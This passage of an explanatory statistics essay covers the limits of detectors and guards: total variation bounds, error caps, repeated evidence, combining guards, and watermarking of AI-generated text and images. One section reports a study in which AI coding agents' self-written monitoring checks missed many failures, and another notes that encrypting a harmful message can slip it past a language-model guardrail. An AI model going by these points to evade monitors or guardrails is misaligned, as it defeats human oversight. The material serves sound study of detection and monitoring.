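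If the city also contained ten real targets and the system flagged them all, only about 4% of the alerts would be correct.

The calculation assumes that each attribute matches independently and with the same probability. Real attributes often go together, since someone who visits one shop on a street probably passes the others. Suppose the 1,000 attributes came in 200 groups of five, and the attributes within each group always matched together. The average would still be five matches per person, but three matching groups would be enough to trigger an alert. About 8% of innocent people would reach that level, producing 80,000 false alerts instead of 226.

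Pollanen also assumes that different people's matches are independent, and argues that positive dependence would make a false alert somewhere in the city more likely. But if each person's own chance of a false match stays the same, positive dependence would make such an alert less likely. The expected number of false alerts would not change, but they would tend to occur together, so there would be more occasions with none.

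The paper's claim that adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure beyond a critical scale is also too strong. In its example, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 reduces the expected number of false alerts from 226 to about 0.3. The system would then miss more real targets, but we cannot tell how many, because the example specifies how often innocent people match (P) but not how often targets do (Q). Pollanen acknowledges that choosing a threshold requires both, and that he has not tested his predictions on a working surveillance system.

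### Capping one error

Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. They remarked that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals are. They assigned no numerical weights to the two errors. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, they wrote, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator", who sets it in their method by choosing the cap on the FPR.

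The best test under a cap is also a likelihood ratio test, so any cap corresponds to some range of weights on a miss relative to a false alarm. In the four-score example, a 5% cap on the FPR means flagging only the 4s. At a base rate of 1%, the weighted rule chooses the same test if a miss counts as much as 9.9 to 49.5 false alarms. At a base rate of 10%, the range is 0.9 to 4.5. Someone who keeps the same cap as the base rate rises from 1% to 10% is therefore giving a miss one-eleventh of its previous weight relative to a false alarm.

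The weighted rule makes sense when we can estimate the base rate and compare the two harms on one scale, as a national screening programme can at least try to do. A cap is more reasonable when the base rate is unknown or unstable, or when the harms are hard to compare. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that practitioners can find a maximum error rate easier to choose and interpret than a set of weights for the different errors. A cap also suits a court or school that wants to limit each innocent person's risk of a false accusation, however common crime or cheating is.

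The cap can apply to misses instead. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) limits the false negative rate and minimises the false positive rate. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) also caps misses, because it caps the type I error and defines a missed cancer as that error. Readers should therefore check which error "type I" refers to in each paper.

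Whichever error we cap, the other may be unacceptably large. Rava and Gang show this with data on whether criminal defendants reoffended. A standard method usually kept type I error within a 25% cap, but its type II error was well above 25%. A test that decides every case may be unable to keep both errors within their caps, because their sum cannot fall below a certain minimum.

Their solution is to leave some cases undecided and cap the error rate among the decided cases from each source. In the four-score example, this method can meet a 10% cap on both errors. If we flag the 4s, pass the 1s and leave the rest undecided, both error rates among decided cases are 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. This rule decides 55% of the cases from each source, and the other 45% need further assessment.

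## How is the overlap measured, and can a real guard reach the limit?

In the four-score example, we found the overlap by adding four numbers. Most guards use evidence that can take far more than four values. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that the language model Qwen has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text of 100 tokens can therefore take about 10⁵¹⁸ forms, and no computer could compare two sources' probabilities for each of them.

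### Why exact computation fails

Computing TV exactly is extremely hard even for simple sources. Suppose the evidence is a list of yes-or-no features that are independent under each source, so that one probability per feature describes the source completely. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* that an efficient method for this case would also let us efficiently count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

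The smaller of two products is not always the product of the smaller factors. Suppose two independent readings of one case, each with four possible scores, come out as 1 and 4. Each source gives this result a probability of 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, so it adds 0.025 to the overlap. Multiplying the smaller probability for each reading would give only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. We therefore have to compare the sources on every combination of readings, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations.

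TV is easier to approximate than to compute exactly. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives an efficient method for independent features, and Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that is correct up to a constant factor. But the words in a text are far from independent. Hidden Markov models are simple generators in which each symbol depends on an unseen state. Earlier work cited by Bhattacharyya's group shows that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of these models, whether their TV exceeds a given threshold.

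### Bounds that are easier to calculate

Researchers therefore often calculate a different measure of how far apart P and Q are, and use an inequality to limit TV. The two most common measures are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC):

KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

BC = Σ √(P(x) Q(x)).

KL is 0 when the sources are identical and has no upper limit. BC is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no overlap. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − BC. If the features are independent, the total KL is the sum of the KLs for each feature, and the total BC is the product of the BCs.

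For the four-score example, KL is 1.140 and BC is 0.7405. Each inequality below turns one of these numbers into a guaranteed minimum for the error sum. The three KL bounds appear in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024).

| Bound | FPR + FNR is at least | Four-score example |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 1 − √(KL/2) | 0.245 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 1 − √(1 − e^(−KL)) | 0.175 |
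| Bretagnolle–Huber, simpler form | ½ e^(−KL) | 0.160 |
| Hellinger | 1 − √(1 − BC²) | 0.328 |
| Exact overlap | 1 − TV | 0.400 |

All four bounds are correct but too low. Someone who knew only the KL divergence could prove that every test has an error sum of at least 0.245, when the real minimum is 0.40.

The Hellinger bound has a short proof. At each x, P(x)Q(x) is the smaller probability times the larger one. The smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV, and since all the probabilities together add up to 2, the larger ones add up to 1 + TV. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

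BC ≤ √((1 − TV)(1 + TV)) = √(1 − TV²),

which rearranges to the bound in the table. BC also limits the overlap from above, because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product. So BC alone tells us that the four-score overlap is between 0.328 and 0.7405.

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound follows from the Hellinger bound because BC² is never less than e^(−KL). It is therefore never the stronger of the two, but it is useful when we can calculate only KL. Pinsker's bound is better than Bretagnolle–Huber while KL is below about 1.6, a threshold that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also uses. Once KL reaches 2, Pinsker's bound guarantees nothing, while Bretagnolle–Huber still gives a positive minimum. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the simpler form by replacing the ½ with e^(−1/e), about 0.69, which raises the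 four-score guarantee from 0.160 to 0.221.

One practical problem with KL is the choice of logarithm. UMass' *Applied Information Theory* (2016) measures KL in bits, using base-2 logarithms, and adjusts Pinsker's inequality to match. The formula in the table uses natural logarithms, so entering the four-score KL in bits, 1.645, would give 0.093 instead of 0.245.

The other problem is that KL is infinite if P can produce something that Q cannot, however rarely. Price's group points out that this happens when one copy of a language model censors swear words and another does not, even if they are otherwise identical. TV is the same in both directions, so we can swap P and Q and use the smaller KL. But if each source can produce something that the other cannot, as in the earlier three-outcome pair P = (0.60, 0.40, 0) and Q = (0, 0.40, 0.60), KL is infinite both ways. The KL bounds then guarantee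 nothing, while the Hellinger bound for this pair is still 0.083.

### Accuracy limits TV from one side only

These bounds require us to know, or at least model, both distributions. Often we have only a detector and some labelled cases. As we saw with the Danish cancer data, any working test gives a lower bound on TV. If a is the detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on cases from P and its accuracy on cases from Q, the bound is

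TV ≥ 2a − 1.

*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) uses this inequality to measure how different two samples are, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. If a detector gets 80 out of 100 cases right from each source, the direct estimate of the lower bound is 0.60. After subtracting a 95% margin, we can be fairly confident that TV is at least 0.51.

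A detector's failure does not show that TV is small. A coin toss has a balanced accuracy of 50% on any pair of sources, including pairs with no overlap. So when researchers report that the detectors they tried did little better than chance, they have shown that those detectors are poor, but the evidence may still separate the sources perfectly.

Michel and Näf give an example in which the choice of threshold can cause a test to miss a real difference. P is a bell curve in twelve dimensions. Q is the same except that 1% of its points come from a shifted bell curve, which makes the TV about 0.0097. They trained a random forest, a standard classifier, and applied it to 10,000 points from each. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it classified 51.2% of the P points and 48.5% of the Q points correctly, which is no better than guessing. At a threshold of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from Q and only 13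 from P, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0009). A threshold of 0.5 would have been best if the classifier's probabilities had been exact, but they were not.

To show that some error is unavoidable, we need an upper limit on TV. The bounds in the table provide one if we trust our model of both sources. A coupling also provides one. If it gives both cases the same evidence 30% of the time, TV is at most 0.70.

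### Estimating TV from samples

We could instead estimate TV itself by counting how often each outcome appears in a sample from each source and calculating TV from the two sets of frequencies. With rich evidence, this estimate is much too high. If we collected two batches of a hundred essays from the same group of students, the true TV would be 0, but the batches would almost certainly have no essay in common, so the estimate would be 1.

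*Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows how much the best method improves on counting. If there are S possible outcomes, counting needs a sample much larger than S to be reliable in the worst case, while the best method needs one much larger than S/ln S. For a million outcomes, S/ln S is about 72,000. This reduction is useful, but it makes no practical difference when there are 10⁵¹⁸ possible texts.

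No method can estimate TV well for every pair of sources when the evidence is continuous. Jiao and colleagues cite a proof that, for any sample size and any method of estimating the smallest achievable probability of error, some pair of sources makes the estimate wrong by almost 1/4 on average. With equal numbers of cases from each source, that probability is always between 0 and 1/2, so a method that ignored the data and always answered 1/4 would never be wrong by more than 1/4. In the worst case, no method can do noticeably better than that. Estimates of TV from continuous data therefore always depend on some assumption about the sources, such as how smooth their densities are.

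The problem becomes much easier if we can look up the probability of any given piece of evidence. Price and colleagues use the identity

TV = average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)), with x drawn from P.

In the four-score example, only scores 1 and 2 contribute, and the average is 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. For two language models, we generate texts with the first, compute each text's probability under both, and take the same kind of average over the texts. About 600 texts are enough to estimate TV to within 0.05 with 90% confidence, regardless of their length. The number of queries does grow with length, because each probability takes one query per token.

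The method needs accurate probabilities, but real systems often return slightly different numbers for the same query. Price and colleagues found that this noise makes a model appear to differ from itself, so they averaged repeated queries to remove the effect. When they compared two settings that turned out to run the same code, the estimated TV kept falling towards the level that noise alone would produce. In another comparison, between settings that did differ, it levelled off above zero.

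This works for comparing two language models, but a detector of AI-written text has to compare a model with human writers, and nobody can look up the probability that a person would write a particular essay. If we have only samples, even checking whether a source of n-bit strings is uniformly random can take on the order of 2^(n/2) samples.

### How a summary can destroy the evidence

A guard usually works from a summary of what happened, such as a score, a list of features or a log. Summarising can never raise TV, because any test on the summary can also be run on the original evidence by computing the summary first. This result is the data-processing inequality, which *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) states for any function of the evidence.

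How much TV falls depends on what the summary merges. Suppose scores run from 1 to 4 and a log records only how far each score is from the middle of the scale. The log then merges score 1 with score 4, and score 2 with score 3.

| Recorded value | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the middle (1 or 4) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Near the middle (2 or 3) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The two sources now look identical. TV has fallen from 0.60 to 0, so every guard that reads this log has an error sum of 1. The earlier summary, which recorded only whether the score was at least 3, kept the full 0.60. A summary preserves TV as long as it never merges evidence that favours P with evidence that favours Q.

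A TV measured on summaries is therefore only a lower bound on the TV of the original evidence. For example, estimates for the language model GPT-2 that first merge its tokens into a few groups give only a lower bound. A small TV between summaries does not show that a guard with access to the full evidence would fail.

### Checks that see part of an execution

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied a practical case of this problem. AI agents wrote programs for tasks such as playing arcade games or managing a simulated online service, and improved them over several rounds. Each program then ran without the agent. For some program formats, the agent was also asked to write checks that would raise an alarm if something went wrong.

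The researchers then changed the environment and counted a program as failing if its performance fell below half its original level. With programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the checks missed 52% of failures in the game Seaquest, 55% in the game Kangaroo, 64% in the simulated service and 89% in AppWorld, where programs compile reports from several apps. The checks caught every failure only in the survival game Craftax, where there were eight.

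In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board went up by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers made the divers swim away, so the submarine never reached one. Rescues fell to zero, but the program never raised an alarm because it only checked the count when the submarine reached a diver.

To find out whether the checks used too little information, the researchers kept each program and its alarm rule fixed and added statistics from the execution record. Some of these were informative, meaning they had changed when other programs encountered the same change in the environment. As a control, they added the same number of unrelated statistics. They also tried 32 statistics drawn at random. The table gives the share of failures missed.

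| Task | Original checks | Unrelated added | Informative added | 32 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Simulated service | 65% | 63% | 4% | 4% |
| Kangaroo | 48% | 48% | 20% | 15% |

False alarms in unchanged environments hardly differed between these conditions. In contrast, no threshold on the original checks' failure rate made them a usable alarm. The theory leads us to expect this, because a new threshold only selects another point on the same ROC curve, while new evidence can raise the curve.

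The study's error rates also give a lower bound on TV. A simple rule, which raised an alarm when a program's success count fell below half its usual level, missed 7% of the Seaquest failures and raised false alarms in 11% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. If those rates are accurate, the TV between the records of failing and working programs is at least 0.82. The programs' own checks missed 52% and raised false alarms in 23%, so their error sum was 0.75, while the lowest possible sum was at most 0.18. The simple rule has an advantage because it closely resembles the study's definition of failure. It was not available in AppWorld, where a program cannot observe whether its report is correct.

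More evidence does not help if the alarm rule uses it badly. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. Explaining that only a broken check would call the agent back worked better, cutting Codex's misses from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Its monitors raised false alarms in 10% of unchanged Seaquest episodes and none in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

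The miss rates are uncertain because the failures were not very varied. Five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, and the 95% interval for the 52% figure is 32% to 71%. The added statistics came from a list the researchers had prepared, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment shows that the execution records contained the missing evidence, but not that the agents would have found it unaided.

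### Tests that take too long to run

Even a guard that sees all the evidence may fall far short of the limit, because the best test may require too much computation. One example comes from cryptography, where a program called a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a longer string that looks random.

Suppose P produces 256 truly random bits, and Q produces 256 bits from a generator with a 128-bit seed. The generator has only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A test can flag a string whenever some seed produces it. This test never misses, and it flags a truly random string with probability at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸. *Pseudorandomness and Combinatorial Constructions* gives this argument for seeds and outputs of any length. So TV is at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, and the minimum error sum is practically zero.

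But the obvious way to run this test is to try every seed. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. For a secure generator, nobody knows an efficient test that does noticeably better than guessing, so every practical guard we know of has an error sum of almost exactly 1.

To describe this, cryptographers consider only efficient tests, and call two sources computationally indistinguishable if no such test has a TPR noticeably higher than its FPR. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) defines this for tests that a circuit of limited size can carry out, and notes that removing the size limit gives the ordinary TV. With the limit, even two sources with no outcomes in common can be indistinguishable.

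This gap between what is possible and what is practical depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* reports that efficiently generated sources can be far apart in TV and still computationally indistinguishable if and only if such functions exist. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), the same condition holds for the existence of cryptographic pseudorandom generators. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, and much of internet security relies on them, but nobody has proved it.

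The gap also narrows gradually as a guard gets more computing power. Pietrzak and Skorski (2017) show in *Non-Uniform Attacks Against Pseudoentropy* that for a generator with a k-bit seed, some circuit of size about 2ᵏε² achieves a TPR that exceeds its FPR by ε. For a 128-bit seed and an ε of one in a million, that size is roughly 3 × 10²⁶ components, which is about a trillionth of 2¹²⁸ but still far beyond any real computer.

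KL can be just as misleading as TV about what a practical guard can achieve. *Computational relative entropy* (Meyer, Raza and colleagues, 2025) defines versions of KL and TV for quantum states, which include ordinary probability distributions as a special case. These versions count only efficient tests, and the paper proves that Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still hold between them. It also constructs pairs of states whose ordinary KL is infinite but whose efficient version is effectively zero. For states that are easy to prepare, this construction again requires a cryptographic assumption.

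Someone who wants to get past a guard can encrypt a harmful message. Without the key, the message looks like random characters, and although a search through all the keys might reveal it, that search would take impossibly long. Some proofs that no perfect guardrail for language models can exist rely on cryptography in this way. None of this shows that ordinary harmful and harmless text are as hard to tell apart.

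## Does more evidence remove the error?

In the four-score example, no test based on a single score can have an error sum below 0.40. Suppose instead that we observe each case twice, so the evidence is a pair of scores drawn independently from the case's source. Under each source, the probability of a pair is the product of the probabilities of its two scores, so statisticians call the distribution of pairs a product distribution.

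The likelihood ratio of a pair is also the product of the ratios for its two scores. A 2 followed by a 4 has a ratio of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the best test flags it, although it would pass a single score of 2. The ratio exceeds 1 when the two scores total at least 6, and is exactly 1 when they total 5. If we flag totals of 6 or more, the FPR is 0.07 and the FNR is 0.21, which gives a new minimum sum of 0.28. The inequality is the same as before, but TV has risen from 0.60 to 0.72 because it now compares distributions over pairs.

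### How fast the error falls

The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is never below the overlap. It also multiplies across independent draws, a rule that *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives for a family of similar measures. The minimum error sum after n independent draws from the same source is therefore at most BCⁿ, where BC is 0.7405 in the four-score example.

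| Draws | Minimum error sum | BCⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.223 |
| 11 | 0.0096 | 0.037 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The bound guarantees an error sum below 0.01 after 16 draws. In fact 11 draws are enough.

BC is one of a family of bounds. The smaller of two numbers a and b never exceeds a^(1−λ) b^λ, for any λ between 0 and 1, and BC uses λ = 1/2. So

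minimum error sum ≤ [Σ P(x)^(1−λ) Q(x)^λ]ⁿ,

and we can choose the λ that makes the bracket smallest. The Chernoff information, C, is minus the natural logarithm of that smallest value, which turns the bound into e^(−nC). This is the exact exponential rate. Kontorovich (2026), in *A homogenization principle for total variation*, gives the corresponding approximation for large n, which is that the TV between n draws from each source is about 1 − e^(−nC).

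In the four-score example, P and Q are mirror images, so the best λ is 1/2 and C is −ln 0.7405, about 0.30. In the long run, each further draw cuts the error sum by about 26%.

For less symmetric sources, the BC bound can be far too loose. Suppose one coin never lands heads and another does so 10% of the time. Only an unbroken run of tails could come from either coin, so the minimum error sum after n tosses is exactly 0.9ⁿ. BC gives an upper bound of 0.9^(n/2), which takes twice as many tosses to reach the same level. Choosing λ = 1 gives exactly 0.9ⁿ.

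The Chernoff rate doesn't depend on the base rate. But Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that the base rate can still greatly affect how many draws we need in practice. Their example also uses a coin that never lands heads and one that sometimes does. Suppose the second coin lands heads 1% of the time, and one coin in 1,000 is of the rarer kind. If we always guess the common kind, we are wrong 0.1% of the time, and we want to reduce that to 0.01%.

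If the rare coins are the ones that can land heads, we need 230 tosses to see a head from 90% of them. If the rare coins are the ones that never land heads, we need 917, because a common coin must be very unlikely to land tails every time. Otherwise, most unbroken runs of tails would come from common coins.

### How many draws a weak signal needs

Suppose that a single draw has a TV of only δ. We can limit the error from both sides using results from earlier sections. A coupling can make one draw from P and one from Q agree with probability 1 − δ, so n independent pairs all agree with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. Any test makes one error on average when they do. In the other direction, BC is at most √(1 − δ²). Together these give

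(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ minimum error sum ≤ (1 − δ²)^(n/2).

The number of draws needed to reach a fixed error sum is therefore at least on the order of 1/δ and at most on the order of 1/δ². The inequalities in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) give the same range through the Hellinger distance. For δ = 0.1 and a target error sum of 0.10, the number needed is between 22 and 459.

A different pair of coins comes close to each extreme. The table gives the number of tosses needed to bring the error sum down to 0.10 for each pair.

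| TV of one toss | One coin never lands heads | Both coins nearly fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22 (0% against 10% heads) | about 270 (45% against 55%) |
| 0.01 | 230 (0% against 1%) | about 27,000 (49.5% against 50.5%) |

With the first pair, a single head settles the question, so we only have to wait until one is likely to appear. With nearly fair coins, no one toss is conclusive, and we have to rely on the total number of heads. The expected difference in that total grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows in proportion to √n, so if the difference between the coins' probabilities of heads is a tenth as large, we need a hundred times as many tosses.

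Most pairs fall between these extremes. Kazemi and Jog (2026), in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, use an estimate that covers any two coins if at least one lands heads no more than half the time. Up to a constant factor, the number of tosses needed to tell the coins apart is the larger probability of heads divided by the square of the difference between the two probabilities. The same difference is therefore easier to detect when heads are rare. For example, reducing the error sum to 0.10 takes about 10,200 tosses for coins that land heads 10% and 11% of the time, but about 27,000 for 49.5% and 50.5%, although a single toss has a TV of 0.01 in both cases.

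### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

So far we have fixed the number of draws in advance. This is wasteful, because some cases are clear after two or three. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in which we decide after each draw whether to continue.

The test keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios. It flags the case once the product reaches an upper threshold, passes it once the product falls to a lower one, and otherwise draws another score. With thresholds of 200 and 1/200, a case that scores 3, 4, 2, 4 and 4 has running products of 2, 20, 10, 100 and 1,000, so the test flags it after the fifth score.

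The thresholds limit the error rates. Every sequence that ends in a flag is at least 200 times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences shows that the FPR is at most 1/200 of the TPR, and so at most 0.005. By the same argument with P and Q exchanged, the FNR is also at most 0.005, so the error sum is at most 0.01.

A test with a fixed number of draws needs 11 to get below that level, but Wald's test needs fewer than seven on average. Under P, the logarithm of the running product falls by an average of 1.14 per draw, the KL divergence. The test passes a case once the logarithm reaches −5.3, and the last score can take it at most 2.3 past that. By Wald's identity, the average number of draws is therefore below (5.3 + 2.3)/1.14, or 6.7. The same bound holds under Q by symmetry.

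Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer draws on average, whichever source the draws come from. An individual case can still take far more than 11 draws, so the method suits problems where another observation is easy to get and delay does little harm.

### When more draws do not help

These results all assume independent draws. If the second score is always a copy of the first, the minimum error sum stays at 0.40. If it is a copy half the time and an independent draw otherwise, the minimum is 0.34, so half the improvement is lost.

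Dependence between draws can also keep the error sum above a fixed minimum, however many draws we take. Suppose 5% of bowel tumours never bleed, and people with these tumours have the same blood readings as people without cancer. However many stool samples we test, we flag these patients as often as people without cancer. Their misses alone contribute 0.05 × (1 − FPR) to the FNR, so the error sum is at least 0.05. Even if the readings are independent for any one patient, they are not independent draws from Q, because a low first reading makes it more likely that the tumour never bleeds and that the second reading will be low too.

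The signal may also weaken from one draw to the next. If independent draws have TVs of δ₁, δ₂ and so on, then by the coupling argument the minimum error sum is at least the product (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)… over all the draws. If the first draw has a TV of 0.60 and each later draw has half the TV of the one before, this product stays above 0.20 even with infinitely many draws. An opponent may also keep every signal weak on purpose.

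Even if the signal fades from draw to draw, more draws can still remove the error if it fades slowly enough. When the squares of the TVs add up to infinity, the BC bound goes to zero. Kontorovich notes that no formula as simple as Chernoff information is known for draws of unequal strength, but he proves that their joint TV is at least 0.1489 times the TV we would get by replacing each source with its average over the draws.

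The reverse does not hold, because averaging can hide a difference completely. Suppose P is two tosses of a fair coin, while Q always gives heads first and tails second. Averaged over the two tosses, Q also gives heads half the time, so a guard that uses only this average cannot distinguish P from Q. A guard that uses the order of the tosses can flag heads followed by tails. It never misses, and its FPR is 25%.

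Sometimes a second draw is impossible. A court that tries someone for a single act cannot repeat the event. It can call another witness, but that witness may have stood next to the first and made the same mistake. In other cases the second draw may come too late. England's bowel cancer screening programme sends another kit after two years. By then, a tumour that the first kit missed may bleed more and be easier to detect, but it may also have spread.

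### Combining several guards

People often respond to an unreliable guard by adding more guards, but whether this helps depends on what the guards observe. If they all receive the same evidence, their combined verdict is still a function of that evidence, possibly a randomised one, however they vote. Together they are therefore a single test, and the sum of its false alarm and miss rates cannot fall below the overlap.

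Letting the guards talk to each other cannot reduce the error below the limit set by their combined observations. Kazemi and Jog study agents who each hold one observation and take turns writing messages on a shared blackboard, where each message can depend on the earlier ones. The full set of messages is a randomised function of the observations, so by the data-processing inequality, the messages cannot have a higher TV than the observations.

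Combining guards can still help if each one uses the evidence badly. Suppose one guard in the four-score example flags only the 3s, with an error sum of 0.85, and another flags only the 4s, with an error sum of 0.55. Flagging whenever either guard does gives the best test, with an error sum of 0.40. Adding a third guard that reads the same score can't lower that sum.

Adding a guard with new evidence can lower the limit, but only if we combine the evidence well. Suppose two guards each have an independent score, and each flags scores of 3 and 4.

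| How we combine the two guards | FPR | FNR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either guard flags | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Flag if both guards flag | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Flag if the two scores total 6 or more | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The second score does not reduce the error sum if the guards report only their verdicts. The guards disagree 32% of the time under either source, so a disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either one. If we keep the scores, we can see that a 4 outweighs a 2. Having one guard flag only 4s also helps, lowering the minimum error sum for the two verdicts to 0.34.

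A test may need more observations if each observer can send only one of a few possible messages, but Pensia and colleagues prove that a good choice of messages limits the increase to at most a logarithmic factor.

The rule "flag if any guard flags" is popular because it can only reduce misses, but it can also only add false alarms. If each guard has an FPR of 1% and their false alarms are independent, the combined FPR of k guards is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 9.6% for ten guards and 63% for a hundred. If their false alarms are not independent, the combined FPR of ten guards can be anywhere from 1% to 10%. A designer can keep it at or below 1% by giving each of the ten guards an FPR of 0.1%, whether or not their false alarms are independent, but each guard will then miss more.

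Suppose each of the ten guards also misses 30% of the cases from Q. If the misses were independent, all ten would miss the same case only about six times in a million. But the cases one guard misses are often hard for the others too. In the worst case, all the guards miss the same 30%, while unrelated quirks in harmless cases set off different guards. The ten guards together would then have the same miss rate as one guard and almost ten times as many false alarms. So before multiplying miss rates, we need evidence that the guards fail on different cases.

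### Watermarks as added evidence

In all of these examples the defender waits for evidence, but sometimes the defender can create it. A language model picks each next word at random from a probability distribution, and the company that runs it can control how the model makes this choice. A watermark is a pattern that the company puts into these choices so that it can later recognise the output.

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally good answers to a question, and the company draws a secret key at random to determine which one the model gives. To anyone without the key, each answer is as likely as before, so a single watermarked answer has the same distribution as an ordinary one, and TV is 0. The company checks whether an answer is the one its key selects. This test never misses the model's output, and if a person writes an answer without knowing the key, the probability of a false alarm is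 at most 1/1,000.

This does not violate the limit, because the two observers have different evidence. The public sees only the text, while the company also sees the key. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes watermark detection as a test of whether the text depends on the key, since human text is independent of it.

If the company reuses its key in the simple scheme, the model gives the same answer to the question every time, and the public soon notices. Although the TV is 0 for a single output, it is above 0 for a collection of outputs.

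Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, found this problem in Gaussian Shading, a published watermarking scheme. Many image models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Gaussian Shading always takes that noise from one secret region. A single image has the right distribution, but images made with the same key vary visibly less than unwatermarked ones.

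Their own scheme sets only the signs of the noise values, which it takes from a pseudorandom code. The signs look random to anyone without the key, even across many images. The company uses the key to check for the watermark: it runs the image-generation process backwards to estimate the noise and checks whether the signs fit the code. It sets an upper limit on the FPR when it makes the key.

Gunn and colleagues prove that, for suitable settings, no efficient test without the key can tell their watermarked images from ordinary ones, even if the tester can request many images. Like the pseudorandom generators in the previous section, their scheme relies on the tester's limited computing power and does not need a small TV. When they trained an image classifier to spot watermarks, it quickly learned to detect every other scheme they tried but failed on theirs. But they warn that the settings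 in their experiments do not meet the conditions of the proof, and they advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical.

### What a watermark cannot do

A watermark can work only when the model has more than one acceptable output to choose from. If a question has only one acceptable answer, the model must give that answer regardless of the watermark key, and a person who answers correctly will give the same one.

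He et al. turn this into an exact limit. They require the detector's FPR, taken over the random choice of key, to be at most α for every possible text. Limiting only the average FPR over human texts would be a weaker requirement, because a detector could meet it and still flag one particular rare sentence every time, even when a person wrote it.

In what follows, P(x) is the probability that the watermarked model writes text x, and not the null source of earlier sections. Consider the probability that the model writes x and the detector flags it. This cannot exceed P(x), because the model has to write x first. It also cannot exceed α, because the key has to be one for which the detector flags x, and the FPR requirement limits the probability of such a key to α. Each text therefore adds at most the smaller of P(x) and α to the TPR, and

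FNR ≥ 1 − Σ min(P(x), α).

Suppose α is 0.01. If the model has 50 equally likely answers, each has a probability of 0.02 but adds at most 0.01 to the TPR, so the detector must miss at least half of the watermarked output. With one possible answer, it must miss at least 99%. With 100 or more equally likely answers, the lower bound on the miss rate is zero.

Longer texts usually offer more choice. Two sentences, each with 50 independent options, give 2,500 equally likely texts, which is more than enough. A name, a date or a short piece of standard computer code may offer almost no choice.

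The limit can be reached. He et al. give an example with α = 1/4 and three possible outputs, a, b and c, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The example uses a random number between 0 and 1 as the key.

| Key | Model writes | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | a | a |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | b | b |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | c | c |
| 2/3 to 1 | a (three times in four) or b | Nothing |

Each output keeps its original probability. A person who writes a or b has a 1/4 chance of a false alarm, and one who writes c has a 1/6 chance. The detector misses the model's output only when the key is above 2/3, so the FNR is 1/3, equal to the limit. The last row is necessary because flagging a or b there too would raise the FPR for that output above 1/4.

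A company can reduce misses by letting the watermark change what the model writes. If the output distribution may shift by up to ε in TV distance, the lowest possible FNR falls by at most ε. In the example with 50 answers, an ε of 0.10 could lower this minimum from 0.50 to 0.40, but the model would then have to give an answer outside its usual 50 one time in ten.

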